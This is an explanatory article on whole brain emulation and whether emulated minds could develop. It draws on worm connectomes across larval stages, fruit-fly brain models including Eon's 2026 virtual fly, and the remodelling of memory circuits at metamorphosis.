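# Developmental stages in emulated and uploaded minds

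## What is copied, and what it means for a copy to develop

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a brain on a computer. Instruments would record the structure of one brain, down to the connections between its neurons, and software would reproduce what those neurons do. An emulation of a particular person is called an upload, and the person or animal whose brain supplies the data is its source. Nobody has emulated a human being. The few models built so far are of very small animals, mainly a roundworm with about 300 neurons and a fruit fly with about 140,000, and all of them leave out a great deal.

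Uploads are usually imagined as copies of adults. The age of the person copied matters because human brains change substantially over roughly their first two decades, and a child's brain differs from an adult's in its wiring, its chemistry and how easily experience alters it. An uploaded eight-year-old might grow up or might remain developmentally eight indefinitely, depending on what the copy contains and what its makers allow to change.

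### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a book-length survey of the field, sharply distinguishes simulation from emulation, two words that people often use interchangeably. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain when given the same inputs and starting conditions, and it may do so by any means. An emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of biological detail. The survey takes this distinction from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), the Oxford roadmap that set out much of the field's agenda.

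*Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) offers a good comparison with weather forecasting. One program forecasts tomorrow's weather from statistics on the last few days, while another simulates the movement of the air. On an ordinary day they may agree, but only the second has much chance of being right in conditions that nobody tuned it for. Growing up is such a condition. A programmer could make a simulation of a child sound older every year by feeding it the speech of older children, without anything in it maturing. An emulation of the child would have to mature for the same reasons that children do.

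The chosen level of detail affects whether an emulation can develop. Sandberg and Bostrom considered eleven levels, from equations that treat a whole population of neurons as one quantity down to the tracking of individual molecules. A model at the level of electrical spikes might accurately reproduce an adult's conversation over an afternoon while ignoring what goes on inside the cells. But adolescence consists in large part of hormones acting on cells, genes switching on and off, and nerve fibres acquiring insulation, so a model that omits these processes has no mechanism that could start puberty.

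### Five ways to make a digital mind

The method that engineers understand best destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, remove the brain, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes signals to the next). As Zanichelli and colleagues explain, electron microscopy captures very little molecular information, such as which transmitter a neuron releases, which receptors sit at a synapse and which channels line the membrane. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until ordinary light can resolve it, keeps more of that information. Both methods record the brain at a single instant, so researchers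 have to infer how it was changing or use evidence from other brains.

A scan that spared the brain would be far more useful for studying development, because researchers could repeat it on the same child every year. It also looks the least likely to be developed. Functional MRI averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, while implanted electrodes can record single neurons but only a few thousand at best, out of about 86 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues think this trade-off is fundamental and describe recording every neuron in a human brain as "permanently out of reach".

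Gradual replacement would avoid the single big scan. Small devices would replace neurons one by one while the rest of the brain stayed alive, until no biological neurons remained. Laboratory work on this is at a very early stage. *Duplicating the Brain*, a paper on brain-like hardware, describes a 2020 experiment in which Keene and colleagues joined an organic electronic device to dopamine-producing cells. The junction worked as a synapse and changed with use.

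Reconstruction from records builds a mind from someone's letters, recordings and videos, without copying the brain. By the definitions above, the result is a simulation. Zanichelli and colleagues make this point about a language model trained on a person's diary.

The last method is to grow a mind in software. Its makers would start from an early state, such as an embryo or an infant's brain, and simulate its development. This leaves less structure to scan, but the method depends entirely on knowing how a brain develops. An adult scan doesn't require that knowledge because it copies the results of decades of development directly.

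### Three meanings of "stage"

A developmental stage is a period of life with its own typical organisation of brain or thought, and people go through these stages in a regular order. The term covers three different kinds of stage, and an emulation could go through one kind without the others.

Maturation, in the strict sense, is brain change that follows a biological timetable, whereas learning follows experience. Small animals mature quickly. Most laboratories that work with larval zebrafish study them five to seven days after fertilisation, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that age differences of days, or even hours, change the brain enough to hamper work on a standard map. Humans take longer. Synapses multiply in infancy, then the brain thins them out through childhood and adolescence and continues insulating long fibres into the twenties.

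The idea of stages of thought comes from psychology. Jean Piaget described four, from infancy, when children learn about the world by handling it, to adolescence, when they can reason about hypothetical situations. An eight-year-old, in the third stage, knows that water poured into a taller glass is still the same amount, but has trouble working systematically through a set of hypotheticals. Lawrence Kohlberg proposed six stages of moral reasoning, which begin with avoiding punishment and end with abstract principles. Robert Kegan proposed five orders of making sense of oneself and others, the later ones reached in adulthood if at all. An adult upload could still have stages left to reach in Kohlberg's and Kegan's schemes, but not in Piaget's.

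Social phases include adolescence as a way of life, working age and retirement. Custom and law usually define them by calendar age, which suits emulations badly. An emulation's subjective time, the time it lives through, differs from calendar time whenever the software runs faster or slower than a brain. An emulated child who ran at a hundredth of normal speed would experience only about five weeks between her eighth and eighteenth birthdays.

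Psychologists no longer take stages very seriously in Piaget's strong sense. He held that thought reorganises as a whole, so that a child who reaches a new stage does so in more or less every area at once. But children can grasp that the number of counters stays the same when someone spreads them out years before they grasp that an object's weight stays the same when its shape changes. Experiments that measure where infants look, and for how long, also suggest that they expect hidden objects to go on existing at a younger age than Piaget believed. Most developmental psychologists now describe more gradual change, at different speeds in different areas, though many keep his broad observations about the order in which abilities tend to appear. Kohlberg's lower stages tend to appear in order when researchers follow the same people for years. His highest stages are rare, and critics have long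 objected that they favour one culture's idea of morality. Kegan's scheme has less evidence behind it, much of it from interviews that trained raters score.

The biological phases are much better established, though their boundaries also blur, so they would be a better test of a copy. It would prove little if an uploaded child had not reached Piaget's fourth stage by twelve, since many ordinary twelve-year-olds haven't either. But if her synapses had not thinned at all by then, something would be wrong with the model.

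### What a copy needs in order to develop

Any model that runs through time has the same basic form. Linssen and Koene describe it as a set of state variables, a set of rules for how the state changes, and stimuli that come in from outside. In symbols:

x(t + 1) = F( x(t), u(t) )

Here x is everything the model stores about the brain at one moment, F is the set of rules by which that state changes, and u is the input from the body and the world that drives the change. A copy therefore develops only if it has all three.

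Development fails in a different way depending on whether the stored state, the rules of lasting change or the inputs are missing. Without the stored state, good rules and inputs might still produce a child, but not the one who was scanned. Without the rules, the child stays as she was on the day of the scan. Without inputs, her mechanisms of growth have nothing to work on, which is a serious problem because some circuits need a certain kind of experience within a limited time (a critical period). The inputs include hormones as well as sights and sounds. Zanichelli and colleagues count hormones among the signals that a model with a body has to encode, and most of the sex hormones of puberty come from organs outside the skull.

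Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT who works on worm emulation, argues in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a connectome alone does not even supply the whole stored state. Biologists have had the worm's complete wiring diagram for decades and still cannot reproduce its brain activity on a computer. Deng concludes that the diagram lacks information a working brain needs, and he wants to add the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

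The line between state and rules depends partly on how detailed the model is. A coarse model might contain a fixed number for how fast a given synapse learns, which makes that speed part of the rules, F. In a finer model, the speed depends on how many receptors the synapse has, which changes over time, so the speed is part of the state, x. In general, the coarser the model, the more its makers have to specify by hand how the brain can change.

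x can be split into four parts: the electrical activity of the moment, the strengths of the connections, the pattern of which connections exist, and the condition of the cells, including their genes, hormones and insulation. Emulations fall into three kinds, depending on which parts F may change. In a fixed emulation, only the activity changes. A learning emulation also changes the strengths of its existing connections. A growing emulation changes all four parts, so it forms and removes connections and models the cellular and hormonal changes behind maturation. Changes in the strength, number or pattern of connections all count as plasticity.

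Suppose we make one copy of each kind from one source, an eight-year-old girl, and give all three the same virtual home, teachers and friends for ten subjective years.

The fixed copy can talk, play and follow a story for as long as ongoing activity maintains the context, but she retains nothing she learns. Her teacher still has to introduce herself some 3,650 mornings after they first meet. The copy could not even improve at a manual skill through practice, as people with very severe amnesia can. With fixed synapses, she might not manage an ordinary afternoon, because synapses in a living brain strengthen and weaken from second to second as part of normal processing.

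The learning copy has ten years of memories and friendships, and perhaps a second language. She also has the wiring of an eight-year-old, with no connection added or removed, and she has not gone through puberty. It is hard to say whether she would think like an eighteen-year-old. She should get most of the way if adolescent reasoning comes mainly from schooling and practice, but if it depends on the brain maturing, she should stall somewhere despite knowing a great deal. Learning and maturation always happen together in ordinary children, so observing living teenagers cannot settle the question.

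The growing copy could reach something like eighteen, provided her virtual body delivers the right hormones at the right times. She would not be exactly the young woman the original would have become, because her experiences would differ. More can also go wrong with her than with the other copies. If the rules removed connections slightly too fast, nobody would notice in the first week, but after ten years the error could have removed circuits she needed.

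### How the 2025 survey scores plasticity and learning

Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on several four-step scales, two of which bear directly on development. The plasticity scale describes the mechanism inside the model, and the learning horizon describes the length of time over which its behaviour shows learning.

| Step | Plasticity | Learning horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Static structure and synapses | No learning |
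| Second | Limited, such as short-term plasticity | Seconds |
| Third | More extensive, such as spike-timing-dependent plasticity | Days |
| Highest | Full, with growth and pruning of connections | Years |

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity is a rule under which a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens when the order is reversed. An emulation can advance in one column without advancing in the other. A learning emulation with only this rule is at the third step for plasticity but might still go on learning for years.

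A fixed emulation scores lowest on both scales, and a model with only short-term plasticity does little better over ten years because its changes fade. A model could reach the top of both scales and still never mature, since adult brains also form and lose connections, and adults learn for decades. Neither scale measures whether a model's changes follow a timetable that leads from childhood to adulthood. The survey has a separate scale for chemical signalling but none for maturation.

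The survey and its companion website seem to differ on whether a model must be plastic to count as an emulation. The website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), requires a model to cover approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate connectome, include a variety of cell types, treat each neuron as at least a single point that adds up its inputs and fires, and keep time at the scale of neural spikes. Plasticity is not on the list, so a fixed emulation would qualify. But the survey's table puts the label "minimal brain emulation" beside the row that includes growth and pruning, which suggests that plasticity is required. That row also requires neurons with several compartments, which the website does not. The survey defines "whole brain" as at least 90% of neurons, while the website defines it as 95% of neurons across 95% of the volume.

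Maximilian Schons, the physician who led the project, sets a higher standard in his own writing. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, he reserves the term "biologically faithful" for models with complete growth and pruning, interacting chemical signals and a virtual body. The lower standard may be enough for an adult who only has to answer questions for an hour, but it is plainly not enough for a child.

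### How far off a human emulation is

As of the 2025 survey, the largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to see synapses was about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, or 0.00007% of the whole brain. It held about 16,000 cells, and reviewers had fully checked 104 of them. Imaging an entire human brain within a decade at present speeds would take around 30,000 electron microscopes.

The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and Schons estimates over $1,000 per neuron for the mouse, which is a better guide to human tissue. A chart in *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring a human map under $100 billion, but this is a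 long extrapolation.

Computing power is closer than the data to what an emulation needs. In 2024 a team at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. According to Schons in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, gave each neuron a fraction of its real number of synapses, and simulated about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of normal speed. At that speed, the eight-year-old's ten subjective years would take 1,200 calendar years.

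Schons is still hopeful, and in the same essay he finds it plausible that his readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably within the next few decades. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, puts human emulation a few decades away and full emulations of the zebrafish and the fruit fly three to eight years away. Ila Fiete, who runs a computational neuroscience centre at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that even the transfer of consciousness could be possible. She thinks the difficulty is going from a few well-studied circuits to a whole brain in which nobody knows what most circuits do.

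Her colleague Alan Jasanoff finds it hard to imagine how anyone could do it with present knowledge, though he adds "never say never". He argues that even a map of every neuron and interaction would not easily explain why people feel anything. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a postdoctoral fellow in Fiete's laboratory, doubts that anyone could check for consciousness, because no theory of it is good enough for a measurement to be trusted. These doubts are mostly about experience, while the forecasts of Schons and the Allen Institute are about a working model, so both could be right. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student who builds AI tools for brain mapping, points to a problem with the forecasts themselves, since researchers have not agreed on what would count as good enough.

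None of these dates is for an emulated child who grows up. That would require knowledge of how brains change over years, which is where the data are thinnest. Recordings that cover most of a brain last minutes to hours. In every species that Zanichelli and colleagues examined, the longest recording is at least a hundred to a thousand times shorter than the animal's lifespan. They found no substantial dataset on plasticity for the larval zebrafish, even though its brain is one of the best recorded.

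## The roundworm: brains scanned from birth to adulthood

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long, and biologists have mapped more individual brains of this species than of any other. It hatches with 220 neurons, passes through four larval stages (L1 to L4) and becomes an adult in about two days. An adult hermaphrodite, the sex that most laboratories study, has 302 neurons. Nearly every worm grows the same cells through the same sequence of divisions, so each neuron has a name, and a trained researcher can find it in any worm of any age.

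### Eight worms at seven ages

The first worm connectome, published in 1986, took 15 years. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how John White's group traced neurons with coloured pens on printed micrographs and pieced the map together from five animals, one of them a larva and one a male. The map did not represent any single worm's brain, and it could not show how a worm's wiring changes with age.

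In *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation* (*Nature*, 2021), Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues mapped the whole brains of eight genetically identical hermaphrodite worms. The youngest had just hatched and the two oldest were adults. The team sliced each worm, photographed the slices under an electron microscope, traced every nerve and muscle fibre, and identified each cell by its shape and position. They also marked every chemical synapse, identifiable by the pool of tiny transmitter-filled sacs on the sending side. They defined the brain as the ring of nerve fibres around the worm's throat and a cluster of cells next to it, which together hold 162 of the newborn's neurons and 180 of the adult's.

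The layout of the brain hardly changed. The body grew from about 250 to 1,150 micrometres and the nerve fibres lengthened in proportion, but nearly all the contact between fibres in the adult was between pairs that already touched at hatching. The number of chemical synapses rose sixfold, from about 1,300 to about 8,000. Some 4,500 of the new synapses strengthened connections between cells that already shared at least one synapse at hatching, raising the average for these pairs from 1.7 synapses to 6.9. Another 1,200 or so joined cells that were present at hatching but not yet connected. Most of the remaining thousand presumably involve neurons that form later.

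Witvliet and colleagues sorted the adult's connections by how they changed across the series. About 43% were stable, meaning they were present from birth and kept their relative strength. About 14% changed with age in the same way in every worm. The other 43% or so were variable, with no consistent trend, and some worms lacked them. Stable connections have 6.6 synapses on average, compared with 1.4 for variable ones, so they hold about 72% of all synapses.

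Genetically identical worms with a nearly fixed set of cells differ in a surprising amount of their wiring, and most of this variation is probably real. Some of it could be error, because a connection with a single synapse is easy to miss. But Witvliet and colleagues found that synapses in variable connections were about as large as those in stable ones, and no cut-off for size or number removed the variable connections without removing stable ones too. When they compared only adults, using their own two maps and the one from 1986, about half of the connections still varied.

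### Snapshots and a law of growth

Each worm was killed for its scan, so no animal appears twice. *DevoTG* (Gayen and Alicea, 2026), a computational study of the same data, gives the counts for each worm. The electrical connections in its table are gap junctions, channels that carry current directly between cells. The last column counts both kinds of connection.

| Hours after hatching | Stage | Chemical connections | Electrical connections | Synapses |
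|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | L1 | 775 | 83 | 1,400 |
| 5 | L1 | 986 | 124 | 2,028 |
| 8 | L1 | 1,012 | 94 | 2,237 |
| 16 | L1 | 1,136 | 209 | 3,020 |
| 23 | L2 | 1,515 | 292 | 4,535 |
| 27 | L3 | 1,525 | 214 | 4,723 |
| 45 | Adult | 2,202 | 291 | 7,867 |
| 45 | Adult | 2,186 | 310 | 8,400 |

Each scan comes from a different worm, although Gayen and Alicea at one point call the set "a single animal series". The drop of 78 electrical connections between 23 and 27 hours is therefore a difference between two animals. Witvliet and colleagues could not map these connections, called gap junctions, completely, so they left them out of their own analysis. Even the two adults, which have the same age and genes, differ by more than 500 synapses. The series also has no L4 worm, so it has no scans from the 18 hours between the L3 worm and the adults, when about half of the growth in synapses occurs.

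Confusing age differences with individual differences affects the conclusions people draw. Gayen and Alicea call a connection stable if it appears in at least six of the eight maps, and only 15% pass. But a connection that formed at 20 hours and lasted for life could appear in at most four maps, so they would group it with connections that formed and later disappeared.

Even a perfect series of scans from a single worm would not give us a law of growth. In the equation from the previous section, each scan supplies part of the state x at one moment, but an emulation needs the rule F that turns one state into the next. Many different rules can fit the same scans. If a connection has one synapse in a newborn and seven in an adult, it may have gained six, or it may have gained twenty and lost fourteen. Witvliet and colleagues saw no systematic removal of synapses, but scans would miss a synapse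 that formed and vanished between them. The two rules would produce the same adult under normal conditions, but possibly very different adults if the worm were starved or crowded.

### Running the newborn's map forward

The simplest way to predict the adult's map from the newborn's on a computer is to multiply the number of synapses on each connection by six. This gives a total of about 7,800, which is nearly right, but it creates no new connections and puts an average of almost ten synapses on each of the newborn's 800. Adults have around 1,900 connections among those same cells, so this method misses more than half of them.

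A better rule would use the regularities that Witvliet and colleagues found. New connections form more often where two cells share a large area of contact at birth. Cells that start with many connections gain more inputs than others, though not more outputs. A cell also tends to strengthen its existing outputs together, while its inputs from different partners strengthen independently. A programmer could turn these regularities into probabilities and simulate 45 hours of development. The result might well look like a worm's brain, but the program would produce a different adult on every run because only a small fraction of contacts ever become synapses. It would also need testing on new worms, since the regularities come from comparing these same newborns and adults.

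A typical adult would be good enough for many purposes, since only about one in seven adult synapses belongs to a variable connection, but not for copying an individual. That requires predicting what this particular newborn would have become, and nobody can check the prediction because the scan killed the newborn. Its genetically identical siblings show only the range of possible adults, and two complete adult brains are too few to show much of that range.

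Mapping more worms seems valuable for studying development, although Zanichelli and colleagues suggest it may have limited scientific value because worms' wiring is so alike. Several worms at each age would let researchers separate the effects of age from the differences between individuals, which the present series can do only roughly. Living worms can also help a little. Researchers can record the activity of a worm's neurons in sessions of 5 to 15 minutes over several days, so in principle they could record the same worm when young and again as an adult, then scan it. They would still have no map of its wiring when it was young.

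The newborn's map also lacks several things that any rule of growth would need. It doesn't show the 82 neurons that have yet to form. Because the worm's cell lineage is fixed, we know when and where they will appear, but only from watching other worms.

Brain scans also leave out gene activity. *A gene expression atlas of a juvenile nervous system* (2025) measured which genes are active in every type of neuron at L1 and compared the results with L4. Thousands of genes differed in activity in neurons throughout the nervous system. Some of the change seems to depend on *lin-14*, one of the genes that time the worm's development. The networks of neuropeptides, small signalling proteins that can act at a distance, also changed between the two stages. These networks matter because signals in the worm often bypass the synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment by Randi and colleagues,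 who stimulated neurons one at a time and measured the response across 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict. The newborn therefore has a chemical network in addition to its wiring, and electron microscopy mostly doesn't show it.

Hormones and surroundings can alter the timetable. A young larva that is crowded or has no food may turn into a dauer, a form that does not eat and, according to *Modeling the Evolution of Biological Neural Networks Based on Caenorhabditis elegans Connectomes*, can survive for several months. Hormones signal the change to cells throughout the body. When conditions improve, the larva resumes development at the fourth stage. Depending on whether it finds food, a newborn with a given brain map could therefore be an adult at two days old or still a larva at three months. An emulation would have to include the hormones, the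 food and a body that grows more than fourfold in length while its nerve fibres stretch to match.

### What worm simulations include

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, is trying to build a complete virtual worm. The working version described in its February roadmap (OpenWorm, 2026) has 302 neurons, 95 muscles and a soft body of about 100,000 particles. The neurons are all copies of one generic model, and every synapse has the same baseline strength. The muscles respond to the neurons, but the neurons get no feedback from the body. A standard run covers 15 milliseconds of the worm's life, and a real worm takes about eleven million times as long to grow from newborn to adult. OpenWorm aimed to replace the generic neurons with 128 distinct classes in September 2026 and add touch in December.

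BAAIWorm, a model from Beijing, connects the neurons, body and surroundings in a loop. Zanichelli and colleagues credit it with basic use of sensory information and a realistic zigzag path. Peking University says that Lei Ma's team plans to add more connectome and behavioural data. Simeon and colleagues instead train artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. These networks can predict neural activity about 20 seconds ahead, but they contain no biological mechanism, so they are simulations with nothing in them that could grow up. As recently as October 2026, *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* focused on getting a small simulation to run on a brain-inspired chip.

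No published simulation appears to take a working worm from one larval stage to the next. OpenWorm's documentation describes one it wants to build, a "Worm That Grows" that would run from L1 to adulthood, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* name the eight-worm series as the data for it. But the February roadmap marks developmental modelling as "Not Yet Specified" and puts it after eight other phases, most of which are unfinished.

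Researchers have modelled the growth of the wiring on its own, without a worm that moves, and several of these models take information from the adult. *The growing topology of the C. elegans connectome* (2021) starts from an adult map of 279 neurons and 2,287 connections and works out earlier networks from the neurons' birth times, so that a connection exists as soon as both of its neurons do. The eight-worm series shows that this is often wrong, since connections among cells present at hatching more than double afterwards. *Phase transition in the economically modeled growth of a cellular nervous system* (2013) does have a rule for growth. In its first version, the probability that a new neuron i connects to an existing neuron j is

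P(i, j) ∝ k(j) · exp(−d(i, j)/δ)

where d is the distance between the two neurons, δ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance, and k(j) is the number of connections that j has. Nearby, well-connected neurons are the likeliest partners. But both k and d are the adult values, so anyone using the rule already has to know a good deal about the adult it is supposed to produce.

Gayen and Alicea come closer to forecasting. They trained a neural network on the worm's cell divisions in chronological order and tested it on later ones. Given one real parent–daughter pair and one random pair, it scored the real pair higher about 84% of the time, against 58% for a similar network with no memory of earlier divisions. But biologists had already recorded the timetable it learned, and it learned nothing about synapses because Gayen and Alicea used the eight connectomes only for description. They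 say the natural next step is to predict which synapses form between one age and the next. Tools for comparing the ages are also improving, and *Exploring neurodevelopment via spatiotemporal collation of anatomical networks with NeuroSC* (Koonce, Emerson and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them.

### What a worm can tell us about people

If genes and an early wiring diagram don't determine the adult wiring of an animal with 302 neurons, they are very unlikely to determine it for a person, whose brain has far more room for chance and experience. However good the model, a scan of an infant's brain would leave much of the adult wiring undetermined. The worm is also the best animal for finding out how much a law of growth has to contain, because a laboratory can raise a thousand genetically identical worms in a week and scan them at any age.

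The worm's brain growth is a poor guide to ours. Worms add synapses and rarely remove them, whereas growing human brains remove a great many. Even a growth rule that fit Witvliet and colleagues' data perfectly would therefore leave out pruning. Worms do learn, for instance to approach a smell they associate with food, but nothing in their two days of growth resembles years of schooling or learning a first language. They also change more gradually than insects that go through metamorphosis, such as the fruit fly.

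The method may not work for humans either. Witvliet and colleagues could compare eight worms because they could find the same named neuron in each of them. Two people share brain regions and types of cell, but a given neuron in one has no counterpart in the other. Scans of a thousand children who had died at different ages would therefore show how the average density of synapses changes in each region, but not what happened to any particular connection.

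## The fruit fly: larval and adult scans, and a brain model that runs

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* hatches as a larva that crawls and eats, spends a few days in a pupal case, and emerges as an adult with wings and legs. Researchers have mapped both the larval and adult brains and turned the adult map into a running model. This makes the fly a good case for asking what a model of one life stage would need to reach the next.

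### The maps

Zanichelli and colleagues list one complete connectome of the larva (Winding and colleagues, 2023) and several of the adult. The larva's brain is much smaller than the adult's. Truman, Price and colleagues (2023) report in *Metamorphosis of memory circuits in Drosophila* that most stem cells in the fly's brain have made only 10–15% of their neurons by hatching. The stem cells make the rest late in larval life, and these young neurons then stop developing until metamorphosis.

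The best-known adult map, published by Dorkenwald and colleagues in 2024, is of a female brain with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. Berg and colleagues released a male map in 2025 and published it in *Cell* in September 2026. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) gives its size as over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The male map includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, but some 26,000 extra neurons can hardly account for 75 million extra connections. The two teams probably also differ in how they detect and count synapses, which matters to anyone who wants to use synapse counts as connection strengths.

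### From wiring to activity

That is how Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used the female map. They took 127,400 neurons from an earlier release and gave them all the same simple rule, known as leaky integrate-and-fire. Each neuron i has a voltage v and a variable g, which stands for the input it has recently received:

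dv(i)/dt = ( g(i) − (v(i) − V) ) / T

dg(i)/dt = −g(i) / τ

V is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts. Under the first equation, the voltage moves towards rest plus whatever g adds, over a time T of about 20 milliseconds. Under the second, the input fades over a time τ of 5 milliseconds. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts, then returns to rest and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. When neuron j fires, the input of every neuron it connects to jumps after a short delay:

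g(i) → g(i) + w(j, i), where w(j, i) = s(j) · n(j, i) · 0.275 mV

Here n is the number of synapses from j to i in the map, and s is +1 if j excites other neurons or −1 if it inhibits them. The map does not show the sign directly. Software predicts each synapse's transmitter from its appearance under the electron microscope. Shiu and colleagues treated a neuron as inhibitory if more than half of its synapses were predicted to release GABA or glutamate, and treated all others as excitatory, including those that release dopamine or serotonin.

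The 0.275 millivolts per synapse is the model's only free parameter. Shiu and colleagues chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would make MN9, a motor neuron for a feeding muscle, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They took the other values from earlier work. With these values, a resting neuron fires only if roughly 160 excitatory synapses signal at the same moment, because the input fades before the voltage can fully respond.

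In each experiment, the researchers make some sensory neurons fire at random moments at a chosen average rate, record which other neurons respond over one second, and repeat this 30 times. When they stimulated the sugar neurons, MN9 fired in every run, as it should, since a hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis to eat. MN9 fired in only one run out of 100 when they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

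### How good are the predictions?

Shiu and colleagues checked 164 predictions against living flies, and 91% were right. This figure makes the model look slightly better than it is. Most of the predictions come from a screen of 106 cell types, in which they used light to switch on one type at a time and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted that 11 types would move it, and 10 of them did. Of the other 95, 4 also did. Since only 14 of the 106 types moved the proboscis, answering "no" every time would have scored 87%, compared with the model's 95%. On the predictions outside the screen, where guessing is harder, the model was right 84% of the time.

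A better demonstration involves a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which researchers had thought helped attract flies to low levels of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, though not enough to override the response to strong sugar. Shiu and colleagues then activated them in real flies. The flies extended their proboscis less often to weak sugar but still responded to strong sugar.

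The model's neurons fire only when something excites them, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect, and the model missed a cell type that seems to work by releasing other cells from inhibition. It also missed the importance of a cell type called Usnea, which probably relies on neuropeptides. The model has none, and it lacks hormones and internal states such as hunger. Its results also depend on the assumption that glutamate inhibits neurons. When Shiu and colleagues made glutamate excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding.

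### Nothing in it changes

Every connection strength w stays constant throughout a run. Only the voltages, the fading inputs and the brief pauses after firing change, so the model returns to exactly its starting state once activity dies away. It is a fixed emulation, if it is an emulation at all. In their survey, Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Philip Shiu, put a completely static network at the "pure simulation" end of their plasticity scale. For feeding and grooming, the behaviours tested, the model's responses do seem to have roughly the same causes as the fly's. But its response to sugar stays the same however many times the input is repeated, apart from random variation.

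The map includes the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures where flies learn which smells predict food or harm. In a living fly, dopamine neurons signal reward or punishment there, which changes the strength of synapses from the smell-carrying cells that are active at the time. In the model, dopamine neurons are ordinary excitatory cells that can make other neurons fire but can't change the strength of their synapses.

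### The virtual fly of 2026

Early in 2026 the startup Eon Systems attracted a lot of attention with a video of this brain model in a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete fly brain emulation to a body and produced several behaviours. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is considerably more modest.

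In the video, the fly follows invisible taste cues towards some virtual banana, stops to groom when virtual dust collects on it, walks on and starts to eat. Every 15 milliseconds, the software converts events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, runs the brain model, reads a few of its output neurons and moves the body. Two types of neuron control steering, for instance, and another controls forward speed. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly the selected neurons affect movement. The company calls the virtual fly's visual system somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

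The leg movements come from separate controllers that engineers trained to imitate walking flies. Eon compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel and pedals without modelling the engine. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but in an animal, much of what corresponds to the engine is also part of the nervous system. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026. The map shows many local circuits that coordinate behaviour together, and Eon's controllers stand in for much of this circuitry.

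The virtual fly has received little independent criticism. Braathen, an Effective Altruism Forum user, at first leaned towards thinking that it might feel pleasure and pain, but became much less confident after reading Eon's account and doubted that it was a whole-brain emulation. Eon itself concedes most of the likely criticisms. It describes plasticity, learning and hormonal changes as "largely missing", and warns against treating the virtual fly as proof that wiring alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does.

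So Eon's fly doesn't learn from experience either. Eon mentions another virtual fly, a 2025 model by Vaxenburg and colleagues, whose controllers learned to walk and fly realistically through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards software for good performance. This training fits an artificial controller to a body, but it doesn't reproduce the way a fly's synapses change when a smell precedes a shock.

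It should be possible to add that kind of change to a connectome. Januszewski and Jain describe a 2026 study of the elephantnose fish that combined the wiring of one part of the hindbrain with other data into a detailed model of how the circuit learns. For the fly, a first attempt could weaken the synapses from smell-carrying cells onto neurons that promote approach whenever the smell-carrying cells are active at the same time as a punishment signal. The emulation would then learn, at least in that circuit, but learning would not take a larva through metamorphosis.

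### What metamorphosis does to the memory circuits

The larva already has mushroom bodies, and it uses them to learn about smells as the adult does. Truman and colleagues traced what happens to 28 of the 32 types of neuron that carry signals into and out of the larval mushroom bodies as the larva becomes an adult. They could not do this from the larval and adult maps alone, because the maps come from different animals and many neurons change shape beyond recognition. They used a genetic switch that labelled particular neurons in the larva and kept them labelled into adulthood, so that they could find the same cells in the adult.

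Four types of dopamine neuron die within a day of the start of metamorphosis, and about 150 new neurons take over their role. Other neurons leave the mushroom bodies. One pair withdraws its fibres and grows out to the brain's visual area, where its form differs between males and females. Many of the rest stay but connect to different partners. Of the 41 types of input and output neuron in the adult's mushroom bodies, only 15 are remodelled larval ones.

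In the lobes of the mushroom bodies, where learning changes the synapses, Truman and colleagues found no pairing of input and output neuron that lasts from larva to adult. They also looked at seven output neurons that serve the mushroom bodies at both stages. Of the 42 possible connections among these neurons, the larva has 7 and the adult has 13, but only 3 are present in both. That is 7% of the possible connections, close to the roughly 5% expected by chance if the adult wiring were independent of the larval wiring.

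The neurons begin to lose their branches within about eight hours, have lost the most by 16 hours, and mostly reach their adult form by 48 hours. The steroid hormone ecdysone triggers the pruning.
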